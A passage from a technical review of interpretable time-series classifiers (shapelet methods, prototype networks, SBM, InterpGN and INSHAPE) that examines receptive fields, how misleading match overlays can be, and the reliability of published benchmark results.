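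Competition seems to improve accuracy. On the 40 development datasets, Castor beat RDST with groups of moderate size, but not with almost no competition or almost complete competition. Across 112 UCR datasets, Castor was significantly more accurate than RDST, Rocket and every other method tested except MultiRocket, an extension of Rocket. Castor had a marginally better average rank than MultiRocket but won on 43 datasets and lost on 50. Samsten and Lee left distances that allow stretching in time, such as DTW, to future work.

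### Learned lengths and irregular sampling

All the methods so far assume regular time steps. Kidger and colleagues instead treat both the series and the shapelet as continuous curves, joining the measurements with straight lines so that the method can handle gaps and uneven spacing. Gradient descent adjusts each shapelet's length along with its values. Doubling the length of (0, 1, 0) gives the same bump at half speed, with values (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0) at the original time steps. After training, each shapelet's length is the same for every series, so this isn't a form of warping.

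In one experiment, 10%, 30% or 50% of the measurements were deleted from three UEA datasets, and the shapelet length was learned starting from the worst of the fixed lengths tried. The learned length scored within one standard deviation of the better of the two results in six of the nine cases, and the best fixed length did so in seven. Learning the length therefore avoids a search over lengths with little loss of accuracy. However, a shapelet can match a straight line interpolated across a gap, so plots should mark which points were measured.

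The distance is also learned, with a weight for each channel. The table compares it with classical learned shapelets and with a distance based on the log-signature. The log-signature is a mathematical summary of a curve, and it stays the same when the curve is traced faster or slower.

| Dataset | Learned channel weights | Log-signature | Classical shapelets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BasicMotions | 90.8% | 80.8% | 96.7% |
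| Epilepsy | 88.4% | 88.6% | 72.9% |
| ERing | 82.6% | 43.3% | 67.2% |
| JapaneseVowels | 97.2% | 53.9% | 91.5% |
| Libras | 67.0% | 67.8% | 62.2% |

Across nine UEA datasets, the version with channel weights was within one standard deviation of the best score on seven, compared with three for each of the others. The log-signature ignores both the speed and the overall level of a curve. Its poor results on ERing and JapaneseVowels might mean that speed matters there, but ignoring the level could also explain them.

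Accuracy rose most on recordings of ten spoken words, from 44.8% to 91.9%. Both methods used the same 40 frequency-based channels. The learned weights were large for the first 15 channels and much smaller for the other 25. People can listen to these shapelets, and the one for "left" captures the sound "eft".

Channel weights make a plot harder to judge by eye. With weights of 1 and 0.1, a gap of 0.5 in the first channel adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while a gap of 3 in the second adds 0.09, so a match that looks worse can have the smaller distance. The weights also weaken the penalty for unrealistic shapelets. The penalty uses the same learned distance, so rescaling can lower the penalty without changing the predictions, as with the autoencoder prototypes.

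### What an overlay hides

The distance also determines where a pattern matches. The table shows the best match for (0, 1, 0) in the series (0, 1, 0.2, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0).

| Distance | Best match | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Steps 1 to 3 | 0.04 |
| Z-normalised | Steps 4 to 6 | 0 |
| Plain, dilation 2 | Steps 7, 9 and 11 | 0 |
| DTW, any length | Steps 8 to 11, or starting at 6 or 7 | 0 |

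A plot that uses the wrong distance can mark the wrong segment of the series. With DTW, the start of the match is ambiguous even when the plot uses the right distance, because the pattern's first zero can align with any number of the zeros before the bump.

This mistake is easy to make. aeon's plotting tool, *ShapeletVisualizer*, draws a shapelet at its best match and has separate settings for normalisation and dilation, both off by default. Someone who passes in only the values of a normalised, dilated shapelet will get a clear plot of a match that the classifier never used. The tool could avoid this, because aeon's fitted *RandomDilatedShapeletTransform* stores each shapelet's length, dilation, threshold, mean and standard deviation, and whether its distance is normalised.

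Even with the correct settings, a plot of a shapelet over a recording can mislead. aeon's plotting tool rescales a normalised shapelet to the recording before drawing it, so a small ripple and a spike a hundred times as tall both appear to fit perfectly. On a nearly flat stretch, the shapelet shrinks until it lies on the line. The aeon tutorial notes that the plotted values differ from the shapelet's own. The tslearn example *Aligning discovered shapelets with timeseries* turns scaling off, so the height of the curve is meaningful there.

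A few additions would make overlays much easier to judge. For a normalised match, the plot could show the factor by which the shapelet was enlarged, which is 5 for the match at steps 4 to 6 in the table. For a dilated match, it could show separate dots at the steps compared with the shapelet, because a continuous line suggests that the values in between were compared too. For an occurrence count, it would need to mark every position below the threshold, not just the best one.

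## How much of the series a prototype match can depend on

If a match uses raw values, a plot with the right settings shows which time steps were compared. A match in latent space is harder to locate in the series, because each latent value can depend on input steps well outside the stretch marked on the plot.

Suppose an encoder has two layers, and each layer replaces every value with the sum of itself and its two neighbours, treating values beyond the ends as zero. The prototype is the single latent value 3, which the encoder produces at the middle step of the series (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The display marks the step whose latent value is closest to 3.

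| Series | Latent values | Marked step | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 4 | 1, 2, 7, 10, 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6, 6, 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 |

The middle series differs from the top one only in its last value, but the mark moves from step 3 to step 2. In the bottom row, the match is perfect and the display marks step 3, where the series is zero. The latent value at step 3 comes entirely from step 1.

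### Counting the steps

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived the size of a latent value's receptive field, the stretch of input that can affect it, for layers that follow one another in a single chain:

$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{n}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i.$$

Here, $k_l$ is the width of the filters in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of steps the filter moves each time. A stride of 2 halves the length of the sequence, so every later filter spans twice as many input steps. For a filter with dilation $d_l$, the term $k_l-1$ becomes $d_l(k_l-1)$.

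Six layers of width-3 filters with dilations 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 have a receptive field of $1+2(1+2+4+8+16+32)=127$ steps. Without dilation, the receptive field would be only 13 steps.

A match to a prototype that spans several latent steps can depend on even more of the series. If the strides are all 1, a match to a prototype of $L$ latent steps depends on up to $L+r-1$ input steps. For a prototype 20 steps long, this is 146 input steps, more than the 144 in a whole ArticularyWordRecognition recording.

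Part of the receptive field usually falls beyond the ends of the series. In a 144-step recording, a match that starts at step 1 can depend on the first 83 steps, and only matches that start at steps 62 to 64 can depend on all 144. The display would mark 20 steps in every case.

Strides make it harder to mark the right stretch of the series. The 0.94 seconds given as the length of ProtoECGNet's short parts is 3/32 of a ten-second ECG, or 1/32 for each of three latent steps. That would be the right stretch only if each latent step depended only on its own 1/32 of the recording.

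### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies to convolutional layers. A recurrent layer passes a running summary from one step to the next, so its output at any step can depend on everything before it. If the layer also processes the series backwards, every output can depend on the whole series.

An attention layer does the same in one operation, since each output is a weighted average over all time steps. The weights add up to 1, so giving more weight to a distant step leaves less for the others, including those in the marked stretch. The aeon version of TapNet contains both a recurrent layer and attention by default. TapNet marks no stretch, but if a fixed window were added to such an encoder, the architecture would give no reason to place it in one position rather than another.

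Most encoders add zeros at both ends of the sequence to keep the output as long as the input, and this padding makes the encoding depend on position. For example, the filter (1, 1, 1) turns the flat series (5, 5, 5, 5, 5) into (10, 15, 15, 15, 10), so the same flat signal has a different encoding at the edges. In the six-layer encoder, this effect reaches 63 steps in from each end. Only the middle 18 latent steps of a 144-step series are free of it, so every match to a 20-step prototype includes some affected steps. A heartbeat near the start of a recording may therefore fit a prototype worse than an identical one in the middle, even though taking the best match over all positions is supposed to discard the time of the match.

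Normalising the whole series before encoding lets distant values change the match however small the receptive field is, as in the earlier example with a bump and a distant spike.

### Where the influence concentrates

The steps inside a receptive field don't all contribute equally to a latent value. In the five-step example, the middle latent value is $x_1+2x_2+3x_3+2x_4+x_5$, because three paths lead to it from the middle step and only one from each end.

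Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured influence by how much an output changes when one input value changes slightly. In a deep stack of ordinary layers, this influence falls off from the centre in a bell-shaped curve. For $n$ layers of width $k$ with equal weights, the standard deviation of the curve is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

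The effective receptive field, the part of the input that noticeably influences a unit's output, grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical receptive field grows linearly. The effective field therefore takes up a smaller share of the theoretical one as the network gets deeper.

Dilation reverses much of this. When Luo and colleagues replaced three layers of a 15-layer network with dilated ones, the effective field became much wider and roughly rectangular. The table compares two encoders with the same theoretical field but very different effective fields. The last column gives the share of the total influence on a 20-step prototype match that comes from the 20 marked steps.

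| Encoder, width-3 filters | Theoretical field | Standard deviation | Influence from the marked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 ordinary layers | 127 steps | 6.5 steps | 74% |
| 6 layers, dilations 1 to 32 | 127 steps | 30.2 steps | 20% |

In the dilated encoder, four fifths of the influence comes from steps that the display does not mark. Both rows assume equal weights and no nonlinear operations, so this share could be higher or lower in a trained network. Luo and colleagues observed that the effective receptive field of some networks starts small and grows during training.

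A recurrent layer can also have a short effective field. If each new summary is 0.9 times the old one plus the current value, a value from 20 steps ago has a weight of 0.12, and one from 100 steps ago has a weight of about 0.00003. The theoretical field is still the whole past, but the marked window could fairly represent the values that mattered. Checking this requires measuring the effective field of the trained network.

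### The stretch ProtoTSNet marks

Małkus and colleagues write that a prototype can be mapped back to the input "taking into account the receptive field", but they give it the same length $L$ in the latent space and in the input. On their artificial data, the latent prototypes are 20 steps long and the figures mark 20 of the 100 time steps. The two lengths should be equal only if each latent step depends on a single input time step, in which case the encoder could not detect any shapes.

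The ProtoTSNet paper gives neither the number of convolutional layers nor the width of their filters, so we can't compute the encoder's receptive field $r$. It does say that the encoder's output is as long as its input, so a match can depend on up to $L+r-1$ steps. The table uses two possible values of $r$ to give a sense of scale. The smaller is the receptive field of a shallow convolutional encoder in aeon, whose three layers have filters of width 8, 5 and 3 by default. The larger is the receptive field of the six dilated layers.

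| Data | Series length | Marked steps | Reach if $r=14$ | Reach if $r=127$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuckDuckGeese | 270 | 3 | 16 | 129 |
| Artificial data | 100 | 20 | 33 | up to all 100 |
| ArticularyWordRecognition | 144 | 72 | 85 | up to all 144 |
| EigenWorms | 17,984 | 180 | 193 | 306 |

With a shallow encoder, the display would mark roughly the steps that a prototype match can depend on in EigenWorms. In DuckDuckGeese, a match could depend on five times as many steps as the display marks, even with the shallow encoder.

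A wide receptive field could also help explain the prototype that covered a substantial stretch of random signal in the test on artificial data. A latent step just past the end of the informative region can still encode part of that region, so the match could have depended on information entirely outside the stretch marked as the prototype.

Projecting a prototype onto a training segment doesn't solve this, because the steps around that segment also affect its encoding. With the six dilated layers, a comparison between two plotted 20-step segments can depend on up to 146 steps of each series.

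### Evidence from image networks

Researchers first measured the problem in image networks, where the receptive field can be larger than the image. The tables in *receptive field*, a software library from Araujo and his co-authors, list a receptive field of 483 pixels for a common version of ResNet-50. Many prototype networks use this version on images only 224 pixels wide, so even the latent vectors at the corners can depend on every pixel.

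ProtoPNet marks the matching part of an image by enlarging the small grid of match scores to the size of the image, as if each latent vector described only the patch in the corresponding position. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it. They compared the enlarged grid with two methods that trace a match score back through the encoder to individual pixels. SmoothGrads averages gradients over several noisy copies of the image, and PRP divides the score among the inputs of each layer in turn.

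They then deleted the most strongly marked pixels, up to 2% of the image, and measured how far the match score fell. On a scale where 200 means no effect, the enlarged grid scored 196 for the prototypes of ProtoTree, a related network, on bird photographs, so deleting the pixels it marked made almost no difference to the match. SmoothGrads scored 181 and PRP 153.

The enlarged grid also made ProtoTree look biased, placing 35.4% of the prototypes almost entirely on the background. PRP placed only one prototype (0.5%) there. The difference was small for ProtoPNet with the same encoder (2.0% against 1.3%), probably because its images were cropped closely around the birds. These results show that a mark can be in the wrong place, but the experiment changed only the marked pixels, so it did not measure how much the other pixels contributed.

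The experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues don't measure that either. In one, they added noise too faint to see, and ProtoPNet matched a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach, though it still classified all the noisy images correctly. But they added the noise only to the patches whose match scores they wanted to change, so the result shows that the network can score two patches differently even when they look the same to people.

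Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether a match also depends on the rest of the image. For each bird photograph, they took the best-matching prototype and drew the usual box around the region it matched. They then used gradients to find small changes, all outside the box, that would lower the match score. The score would not have changed if it had depended only on the pixels inside the box.

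| Network | Fall in match score | Box area no longer shared | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG16 encoder | 7.0% | 17.9% | 71.0% | 64.9% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

The third column is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that only one of them covers. TesNet, which measures similarity by projecting latent vectors onto the prototypes instead of by distance, had the most stable match scores. Its accuracy still fell by nearly six points, presumably because the changes affected other prototypes' matches too.

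These are close to worst cases, because Sacha and colleagues searched for harmful changes, and neural networks are known to be sensitive to changes found this way. An ordinary change of background might matter much less. The figures are also for images, so they don't give the size of the effect in a time-series network, which will depend on the encoder, the length of the series and how much the unmarked steps vary between recordings.

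### Changing everything outside the mark

The same test is easy to run on a time series. A program records the position of the best match and its latent distance, keeps the marked time steps, replaces the rest and measures the distance again. It should report the new distance at both the original position and the new best one.

In the five-step example, changing the last value from 0 to 4 raises the squared distance at step 3 from 0 to 16, but the new best match, at step 2, has a distance of only 1. The distance at the original position shows how much the match depended on its surroundings. The new best match can be close only because the replacement happened to contain something similar.

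Replacing the unmarked steps with zeros is easy, but it creates a sharp jump at each end of the marked stretch and leaves the rest of the recording flat, unlike anything in the training data. Copying those steps from a recording of another class is more realistic, although the joins may need smoothing. Repeating this with many recordings shows the typical influence of the unmarked steps, while a gradient search like Sacha's comes closer to finding their largest possible influence.

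If the program normalises whole series, it should run the test once with the original mean and standard deviation and once with values recomputed from the changed series. The difference between the two results is the effect of normalisation. With the original values, changes outside the theoretical receptive field should not alter the distance at all. If they do, some operation that the receptive-field formula doesn't cover is using information from outside the field.

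Reporting latent distances is better than reporting percentage changes in the match score, because percentage changes make a close match seem more fragile than a poor one. With ProtoTSNet's formula, increasing the squared distance from 0.01 to 0.10 lowers the similarity by about 48%, but increasing it from 1.00 to 1.09 lowers it by only 6%.

The prototype needs the same test, since its encoding depends on the rest of the training recording. One can also estimate how long the mark should have been by widening the preserved stretch until the distance nearly returns to its original value.

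### Remedies and their costs

Matching on raw values avoids this problem because the distance between a shapelet and a window depends on no other part of the series, unless the whole series has been normalised. The drawback is that designers lose the benefits of the encoder and have to choose explicitly which changes of height and speed the distance should ignore.

With aeon's shallow, three-layer encoder, a match to a 20-step prototype can depend on at most 33 steps of the series, so the mark leaves out at most 13 of them. But the encoder can't combine events that are further apart, such as successive heartbeats in a rhythm disorder, unless the prototype is longer.

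The image results are mixed. Sacha and colleagues attribute the smaller fall with the VGG16 encoder to its narrower field, although ProtoPNet was also 5.4 points less accurate with it. But with VGG19, a deeper relative, Xu-Darme and colleagues had to delete about 7% of the image to remove most of a match, compared with under 2% with ResNet-50. They took this as a sign that the effective field was wider with VGG19. A narrow theoretical field limits how far influence can reach, but it doesn't ensure that the influence is concentrated inside the mark.

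Le Naour, Agoua and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable time series neural representation for classification purposes*, designed an encoder that turns a univariate series into a short sequence of codes, and they required each code to depend on a known portion of the series. Each block of the encoder applies width-3 filters and then halves the sequence, so $B$ blocks have a receptive field of $2^{B+1}-1$ steps, or 31 for four blocks.

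The halving step can still make a code depend on values far outside the calculated field. To ensure that shifting a pattern in time doesn't change its codes, the encoder keeps either the odd-numbered values or the even-numbered ones, whichever have the larger sum of absolute values. From (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), it keeps the odd positions, (1, 1, 0). If the last value becomes 3, it keeps the even positions, (0, 0, 3), and both original peaks disappear. A change at one end of a long series can therefore alter codes at the other end.

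Training can also make matches more local. Sacha and colleagues ran each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the marked region blacked out, and penalised differences between the two sets of match scores. They also used random masking, hiding or distorting random rectangles in the training images.

| ProtoPNet training | Fall in match score, birds | Accuracy, birds | Fall in match score, cars | Accuracy, cars |
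|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% | 76.4% | 28.4% | 88.1% |
| Random masking | 5.0% | 78.6% | 28.3% | 88.1% |
| Random masking and alignment | 1.7% | 76.5% | 1.3% | 88.0% |

Random masking adds almost no computation, but it had no effect on the car data. The alignment penalty worked on both datasets with almost no loss of accuracy compared with ordinary training, although the extra pass increased training time by about 40%. The penalty is the most promising remedy for a network that needs a deep encoder. It might work less well for time series in which the surroundings carry useful information. A pause in breathing, for example, is a flat stretch between breaths, and a short prototype trained to ignore those breaths could not distinguish it from any other flat stretch.

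Another option is to keep the network unchanged and replace the fixed window with an attribution through the encoder, as Xu-Darme and colleagues did. This can mark distant steps that matter and leave out steps inside the window that don't. But attribution is a post-hoc method that raises its own questions about stability and faithfulness, and the model's main attraction was that it didn't need one. The marked steps may also be scattered across the recording, which makes them hard to read as a pattern.

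The easiest remedy is to plot the full receptive field, with dark shading for the steps that correspond to the latent prototype and light shading for the other steps that could have affected the match. This requires only the layer settings, and it works for any convolutional encoder without whole-series operations. With the shallow encoder, a user would see 20 dark steps with a light margin. With the six dilated layers on a 144-step recording, the shading would cover more than half of the series for a match at either end, and all of it for a match near the middle.

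## From match scores to a class decision

Even when a match depends only on the marked stretch, it is usually one of dozens or hundreds that the model combines into one label. Most often, as in ProtoTSNet, the model computes a weighted sum of the match scores for each class, then uses softmax to turn the sums into probabilities. How much a plotted match affects the decision depends on the weights and on all the matches that the plot leaves out.

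Wen and colleagues designed their Shapelet Bottleneck Model (SBM) so that its classifier receives only the match scores for a series. They also combined SBM with a deep network in a second model, InterpGN.

### Gaussian match scores

SBM converts distances into scores between 0 and 1. The score for shapelet $k$ is

$$p_k=\max_j e^{-(\varepsilon\,\delta_{k,j})^2},$$

where $\delta_{k,j}$ is the distance from the shapelet to the window starting at step $j$, and $\varepsilon$ controls how quickly the score falls. The default is 1.

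| Distance | Score, $\varepsilon=1$ | Score, $\varepsilon=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

This removes much of the benefit of moving shapelets away from the data. In the earlier example with bumps of height 1 and 2, the gap between the two squared distances kept growing as the shapelet got taller. The gap between the two Gaussian scores is widest at a shapelet height of 2.27, and at height 5 both scores are below 0.001.

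On 28 UEA datasets, Wen and colleagues compared the Gaussian score with one based on a learned distance threshold. The Gaussian version was slightly more accurate (73.4% against 72.2%), and its important shapelets were closer to real data.

A steeper score pulls shapelets closer still but lowers accuracy, which fell on all 30 datasets from 72.6% at $\varepsilon=1$ to 58.6% at 5 and 41.5% at 10. SBM's shapelets start from random values, and with a steep score most of them probably start so far from the data that their scores and gradients are almost zero, so training can barely adjust them.

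### Reading the weights

SBM learns ten shapelets for each of six lengths in every channel. For UWaveGestureLibrary, which has three channels and eight gestures, that makes 180 shapelets and 1,440 weights. Training adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights to push the unnecessary ones towards zero.

The default penalty is weak. Averaged over the 30 datasets, it left 41% of the weights above 0.1 in absolute value and 8% above 0.5. At that rate, each gesture would have about 74 shapelets with a weight above 0.1. Making the penalty 50 times stronger cut the share above 0.1 to 10% and lowered accuracy by only one point, to 71.6%, which is a worthwhile loss for anyone who wants to interpret the model.

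Wen and colleagues interpret each weight by its sign. A positive weight means that series of the class should contain the shapelet, a negative weight means that they shouldn't, and a zero weight means that the shapelet is unrelated to the class. But softmax depends only on differences between class totals, so adding the same number to a shapelet's weights for every class changes no prediction. For example, weights of 3, 1 and 0 for classes A, B and C give the same predictions as weights of 2, 0 and −1. Under these rules, series of class B should contain the shapelet with the first set of weights, but the shapelet is unrelated to class B with the second.

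The penalty is lower for the second version, because the absolute values add up to 3 instead of 4. With two classes, different versions often have the same penalty. For example, weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and −0.5, or 0 and −1 all give the same predictions and the same penalty. The difference between two classes' weights is safer to report, because it is the same in every version.

### Evidence from absence

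Wen and colleagues explain a single prediction by listing the shapelets with the largest product of weight and match score. An absent shapelet has a score near zero, so it cannot appear on the list, even if its absence decided the class.

Suppose every heartbeat contains a spike, and only those of class A also contain a small bump. A model has one shapelet for the spike and one for the bump, each with a score of 1 if its pattern is present and 0 if not.

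| | Weight of spike | Weight of bump | Total, spike and bump | Total, spike only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Class B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model labels both kinds of heartbeat correctly. It assigns a heartbeat to class B because the bump is missing, but the explanation would be that the heartbeat contains the spike, which every heartbeat contains.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the most important shapelet for a class may not resemble anything in that class, and that the model may choose the class because the patterns of the others are missing. In UWaveGestureLibrary, for example, the most important shapelet for the "angle" gesture may not capture that gesture's main trend. They found this problem more pronounced on datasets with two classes, where they suggest using a single rule instead of one per class.

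Negative weights, which ProtoTSNet also uses, don't solve this, because a negative weight times a score of zero is still zero. A display could instead list the patterns that would have favoured the runner-up class but weren't found. In the example, it would show the bump and mark it as missing.

### Count, order and position

Taking the best match discards when and how often a pattern occurs, as well as the order of different patterns, before the classifier applies its weights. The series (0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 0, 1, 0) both contain exact copies of the shapelets (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), so they get identical scores, and no classifier that receives only those scores can distinguish them.

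Lee and colleagues tested four shapelet models on two artificial datasets in which every series had two peaks, each 11 steps long. In one dataset, the class depended on whether the upward or the downward peak came first. In the other, it depended on whether the peaks were 20 or 50 steps apart. Restricted to shapelets of 11 steps, the models scored between 49.8% and 55.2%, which is close to guessing. ShapeConv was one of the four, and its more flexible classifier, a small neural network that takes the distances as input, didn't help.

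Lee and colleagues say that the same models can reach perfect accuracy if the shapelets are allowed to be long enough to span both peaks. But the marked stretch then includes everything between the peaks, so a reader can't tell whether the shape, the order or the spacing determined the class.

A weighted sum also can't represent a pattern that matters only when another is present. Wen and colleagues tried adding a term for every pair of shapelets and, separately, an attention mechanism. Neither addition raised the average score on the nine UEA datasets they report. The plain sum averaged 70.1%, compared with 68.8% for the version with pairs and 68.6% for the one with attention.

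### A gate based on confidence

InterpGN's answer to the lost information is to run a deep network on the full series alongside SBM. The default is a fully convolutional network (FCN). A gate then sets the balance between the two according to how confident SBM is. If SBM gives the $C$ classes the probabilities $\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_C$, the gate is

$$\eta=\frac{C\sum_c \hat r_c^2-1}{C-1}.$$

For three classes with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the squares add up to 0.66, so $\eta=(3\times0.66-1)/2=0.49$.

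| SBM's probabilities | Weight on SBM | Weight on the deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

InterpGN mixes the raw scores and not the probabilities:

$$h=\eta\,r+(1-\eta)\,z,$$

where $r$ holds SBM's class scores and $z$ the deep network's. The weights therefore don't measure each part's influence. SBM's scores in the worked example could be (2.08, 0, 0). If the deep network's scores are (0, 5, 0), the mixture is (1.02, 2.55, 0), and the second class wins with a probability of 77%, although SBM gave it 10%. A plot of SBM's best matches would then explain a label that InterpGN did not return.

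InterpGN can also drop the deep network whenever the gate exceeds a threshold, so that the shapelets alone determine those predictions. But the default threshold is 1, which the gate never exceeds, so the deep network contributed to practically every prediction behind the headline results. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduced average accuracy by only 0.35 points. That would be a much better default, because users would know which predictions the shapelets fully explain. (The worked example, at 0.49, would narrowly miss.)

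### What the deep network adds

On the 30 UEA datasets, SBM averaged 72.6% alone and 76.0% as part of InterpGN. The FCN alone averaged 74.6%, so it achieved most of this improvement without shapelets. The average gate value was 0.44. The gate values for individual datasets below come from a separate experiment.

| Dataset | SBM | FCN | InterpGN | Average gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 35.7% | 61.2% | 61.7% | 0.02 |
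| Heartbeat | 73.6% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 0.25 |
| PEMS-SF (road traffic) | 85.1% | 82.4% | 87.3% | 0.48 |
| SpokenArabicDigits | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.96 |

On Handwriting, InterpGN relies almost entirely on its deep network. On PEMS-SF, it beats both of its parts. Combining the parts can also lower the score, as on the atrial fibrillation recordings, where SBM alone scored 45.3% and InterpGN scored 33.3%. That test set has only 15 recordings, though, so the gap amounts to fewer than two recordings.

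The gate measures SBM's confidence, which can be high even when its predictions are wrong. When Wen and colleagues replaced the FCN with a transformer called PatchTST, the average gate on PEMS-SF rose to 0.98 while accuracy fell to 20.6%. SBM scores 85.1% on the same dataset when trained alone. A failed training run may explain the low accuracy, but the gate value gave no indication of a problem.

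Wen and colleagues also tried to predict which intensive-care patients would survive their hospital stay. They used nine measurements, such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, from the first 48 hours of 3,000 records in the MIMIC-III database. Half of the records came from survivors.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapelet transform with random forest | 65.3% | 61.5% | 66.6% |
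| FCN | 69.3% | 63.4% | 73.4% |
| SBM | 65.8% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| InterpGN | 70.3% | 56.9% | 78.4% |

The paper labels survivors as the positive cases. If the reported recall is for survivors, InterpGN correctly classified 57% of them and about 84% of the patients who died, while SBM correctly classified about 66% of each group. InterpGN therefore misclassified more survivors and far fewer of the patients who died, which the overall gain of 4.5 points does not show.

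The published explanations for two patients come from SBM, the less accurate model. Its prediction that one patient would survive is based partly on a rapid fall in blood pressure. That is usually a warning sign in intensive care, so a doctor would want to know whether the model found a real pattern or a coincidence in the data.

### INSHAPE shows its classifier only part of the series

INSHAPE, by Lee and colleagues, cuts a series into segments, keeps some and replaces the rest with zeros. A deep network then classifies the series from what remains rather than from match scores. The kept segments are the explanation, so its patterns always come from the series itself.

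The cuts come from an algorithm called PELT, which minimises

$$\sum_m \text{cost}(\text{segment}_m)+\beta\times(\text{number of cuts}).$$

The cost is low when the values in a segment behave alike. For illustration, take the squared differences from the segment's average as the cost. The series (1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4) costs 13.5 as a single segment and nothing if cut in the middle, so PELT makes the cut when $\beta$ is below 13.5. (INSHAPE uses a more flexible cost.)

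A small transformer, the selector, takes each segment separately and outputs the probability of keeping it. If it keeps only the second segment above, the classifier receives (0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4). The zeros preserve the segment's position, so the classifier can use the order and spacing that best-match scores discard. Training adjusts the selector and classifier together to reduce the classification error plus a penalty for keeping more segments.

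INSHAPE kept an average of 2.4 segments per series on the UCR archive and 1.5 on the UEA archive. The segments were long, covering 49% of each UCR series and 55% of each UEA series. A reader shown half of a heartbeat recording still has a lot to search.

### How little the top shapelet decides

Lee and colleagues then measured how much of the older models' accuracy comes from the shapelets a display would show. They ranked each model's shapelets by the absolute size of their weights and ran the classification with only the highest-ranked ones. The table gives averages over the 128 UCR datasets. The last column is the share of a series that the full set of shapelets covers when each is placed at its best match.

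| Model | Top shapelet | Top three | All | Covered by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned shapelets (2014 method) | 41.6% | 40.3% | 62.6% | 98.5% |
| ShapeNet | 32.5% | 34.4% | 72.1% | 89.4% |
| SBM | 40.2% | 42.2% | 73.8% | 98.1% |

Guessing evenly among the classes would average about 28% on these datasets. On the UEA archive, where guessing would average 22%, SBM scored 25.2% with only its top shapelet and 72.8% with all of them.

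The top match explains very little of what these models do, and showing every match marks nearly the whole series. This is strong evidence against the usual display, but weaker evidence that the models need so many shapelets. With a single shapelet, SBM's published formula multiplies each class's weight by the same positive match score. The class with the largest weight therefore wins for every series, however well the shapelet matches, so a single shapelet was guaranteed to score low in this test.

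The older models were also trained with all their shapelets available, while INSHAPE was trained to classify from a few segments. A fairer comparison would retrain each model with one, two or three shapelets. So few can be enough, as in Ye and Keogh's decision tree for classifying leaves, which needed only one shapelet.

### Soft weights or hard choices

The method most similar to INSHAPE is SoftShape, from *Learning Soft Sparse Shapes for Efficient Time-Series Classification* (2025). It keeps every subsequence to avoid losing information, and weights each by how much it contributes to classification. Lee and colleagues object that its explanation is incomplete because the subsequences it ranks as unimportant still affect the prediction.

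Their results support the objection. The original SoftShape averaged 84.0% on the UCR archive, practically the same as INSHAPE. When they kept only the top-ranked segments, which cover about as much of each series as INSHAPE's do, the average fell to 78.2%, so the low-ranked segments apparently contributed almost six percentage points.

INSHAPE's advantage over SoftShape is therefore its explanation, not its accuracy. On the UEA archive, INSHAPE averaged 74.3%, against 72.8% for SBM, but was less accurate than SBM on 14 of the 30 datasets. InterpGN's published average is higher, at 76.0%. Lee and colleagues left InterpGN out of their main comparison because its deep network processes the whole series.

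### Reruns that disagree

Some of these averages depend heavily on who ran the experiment. For example, ShapeConv's UCR average was 85.1% when Qu and colleagues ran it and 74.8% when Lee and colleagues did. Lee and colleagues included three more datasets, but even a score of zero on all three would only lower the original average to 83.1%.

The data split also differs. Lee and colleagues pooled the UCR training and test series and used 60% for training, which gives many datasets far more training data than the official split. FreezerSmallTrain, for example, goes from 28 training series to about 1,700. ShapeConv still scored 50.0% there, the same as random guessing between two classes, while SBM scored 86.6%. Some of the ShapeConv runs probably failed to learn anything.

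Lee and colleagues used the official splits on the UEA archive, but ShapeConv still averaged 66.6% instead of the published 75.0%. Part of the gap may be due to settings, because Qu and colleagues tuned theirs for each dataset, while Lee and colleagues used those supplied with the code. SBM scored almost the same in both papers that tested it there, at 72.6% and 72.8%.

The detailed UCR results list ShapeNet at 98.2% on GestureMidAirD1, a 26-class dataset on which no other method exceeds 66%, but at only 55.8% on the two-class Coffee dataset. This looks like a clerical error, and ShapeNet's scores were probably listed beside the wrong datasets. That wouldn't change ShapeNet's average accuracy, but it would make every count of wins and every average rank in the comparison unreliable. Qu and colleagues call average accuracy "meaningless to some extent" in a footnote to their results.

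### Selectors that give away the class

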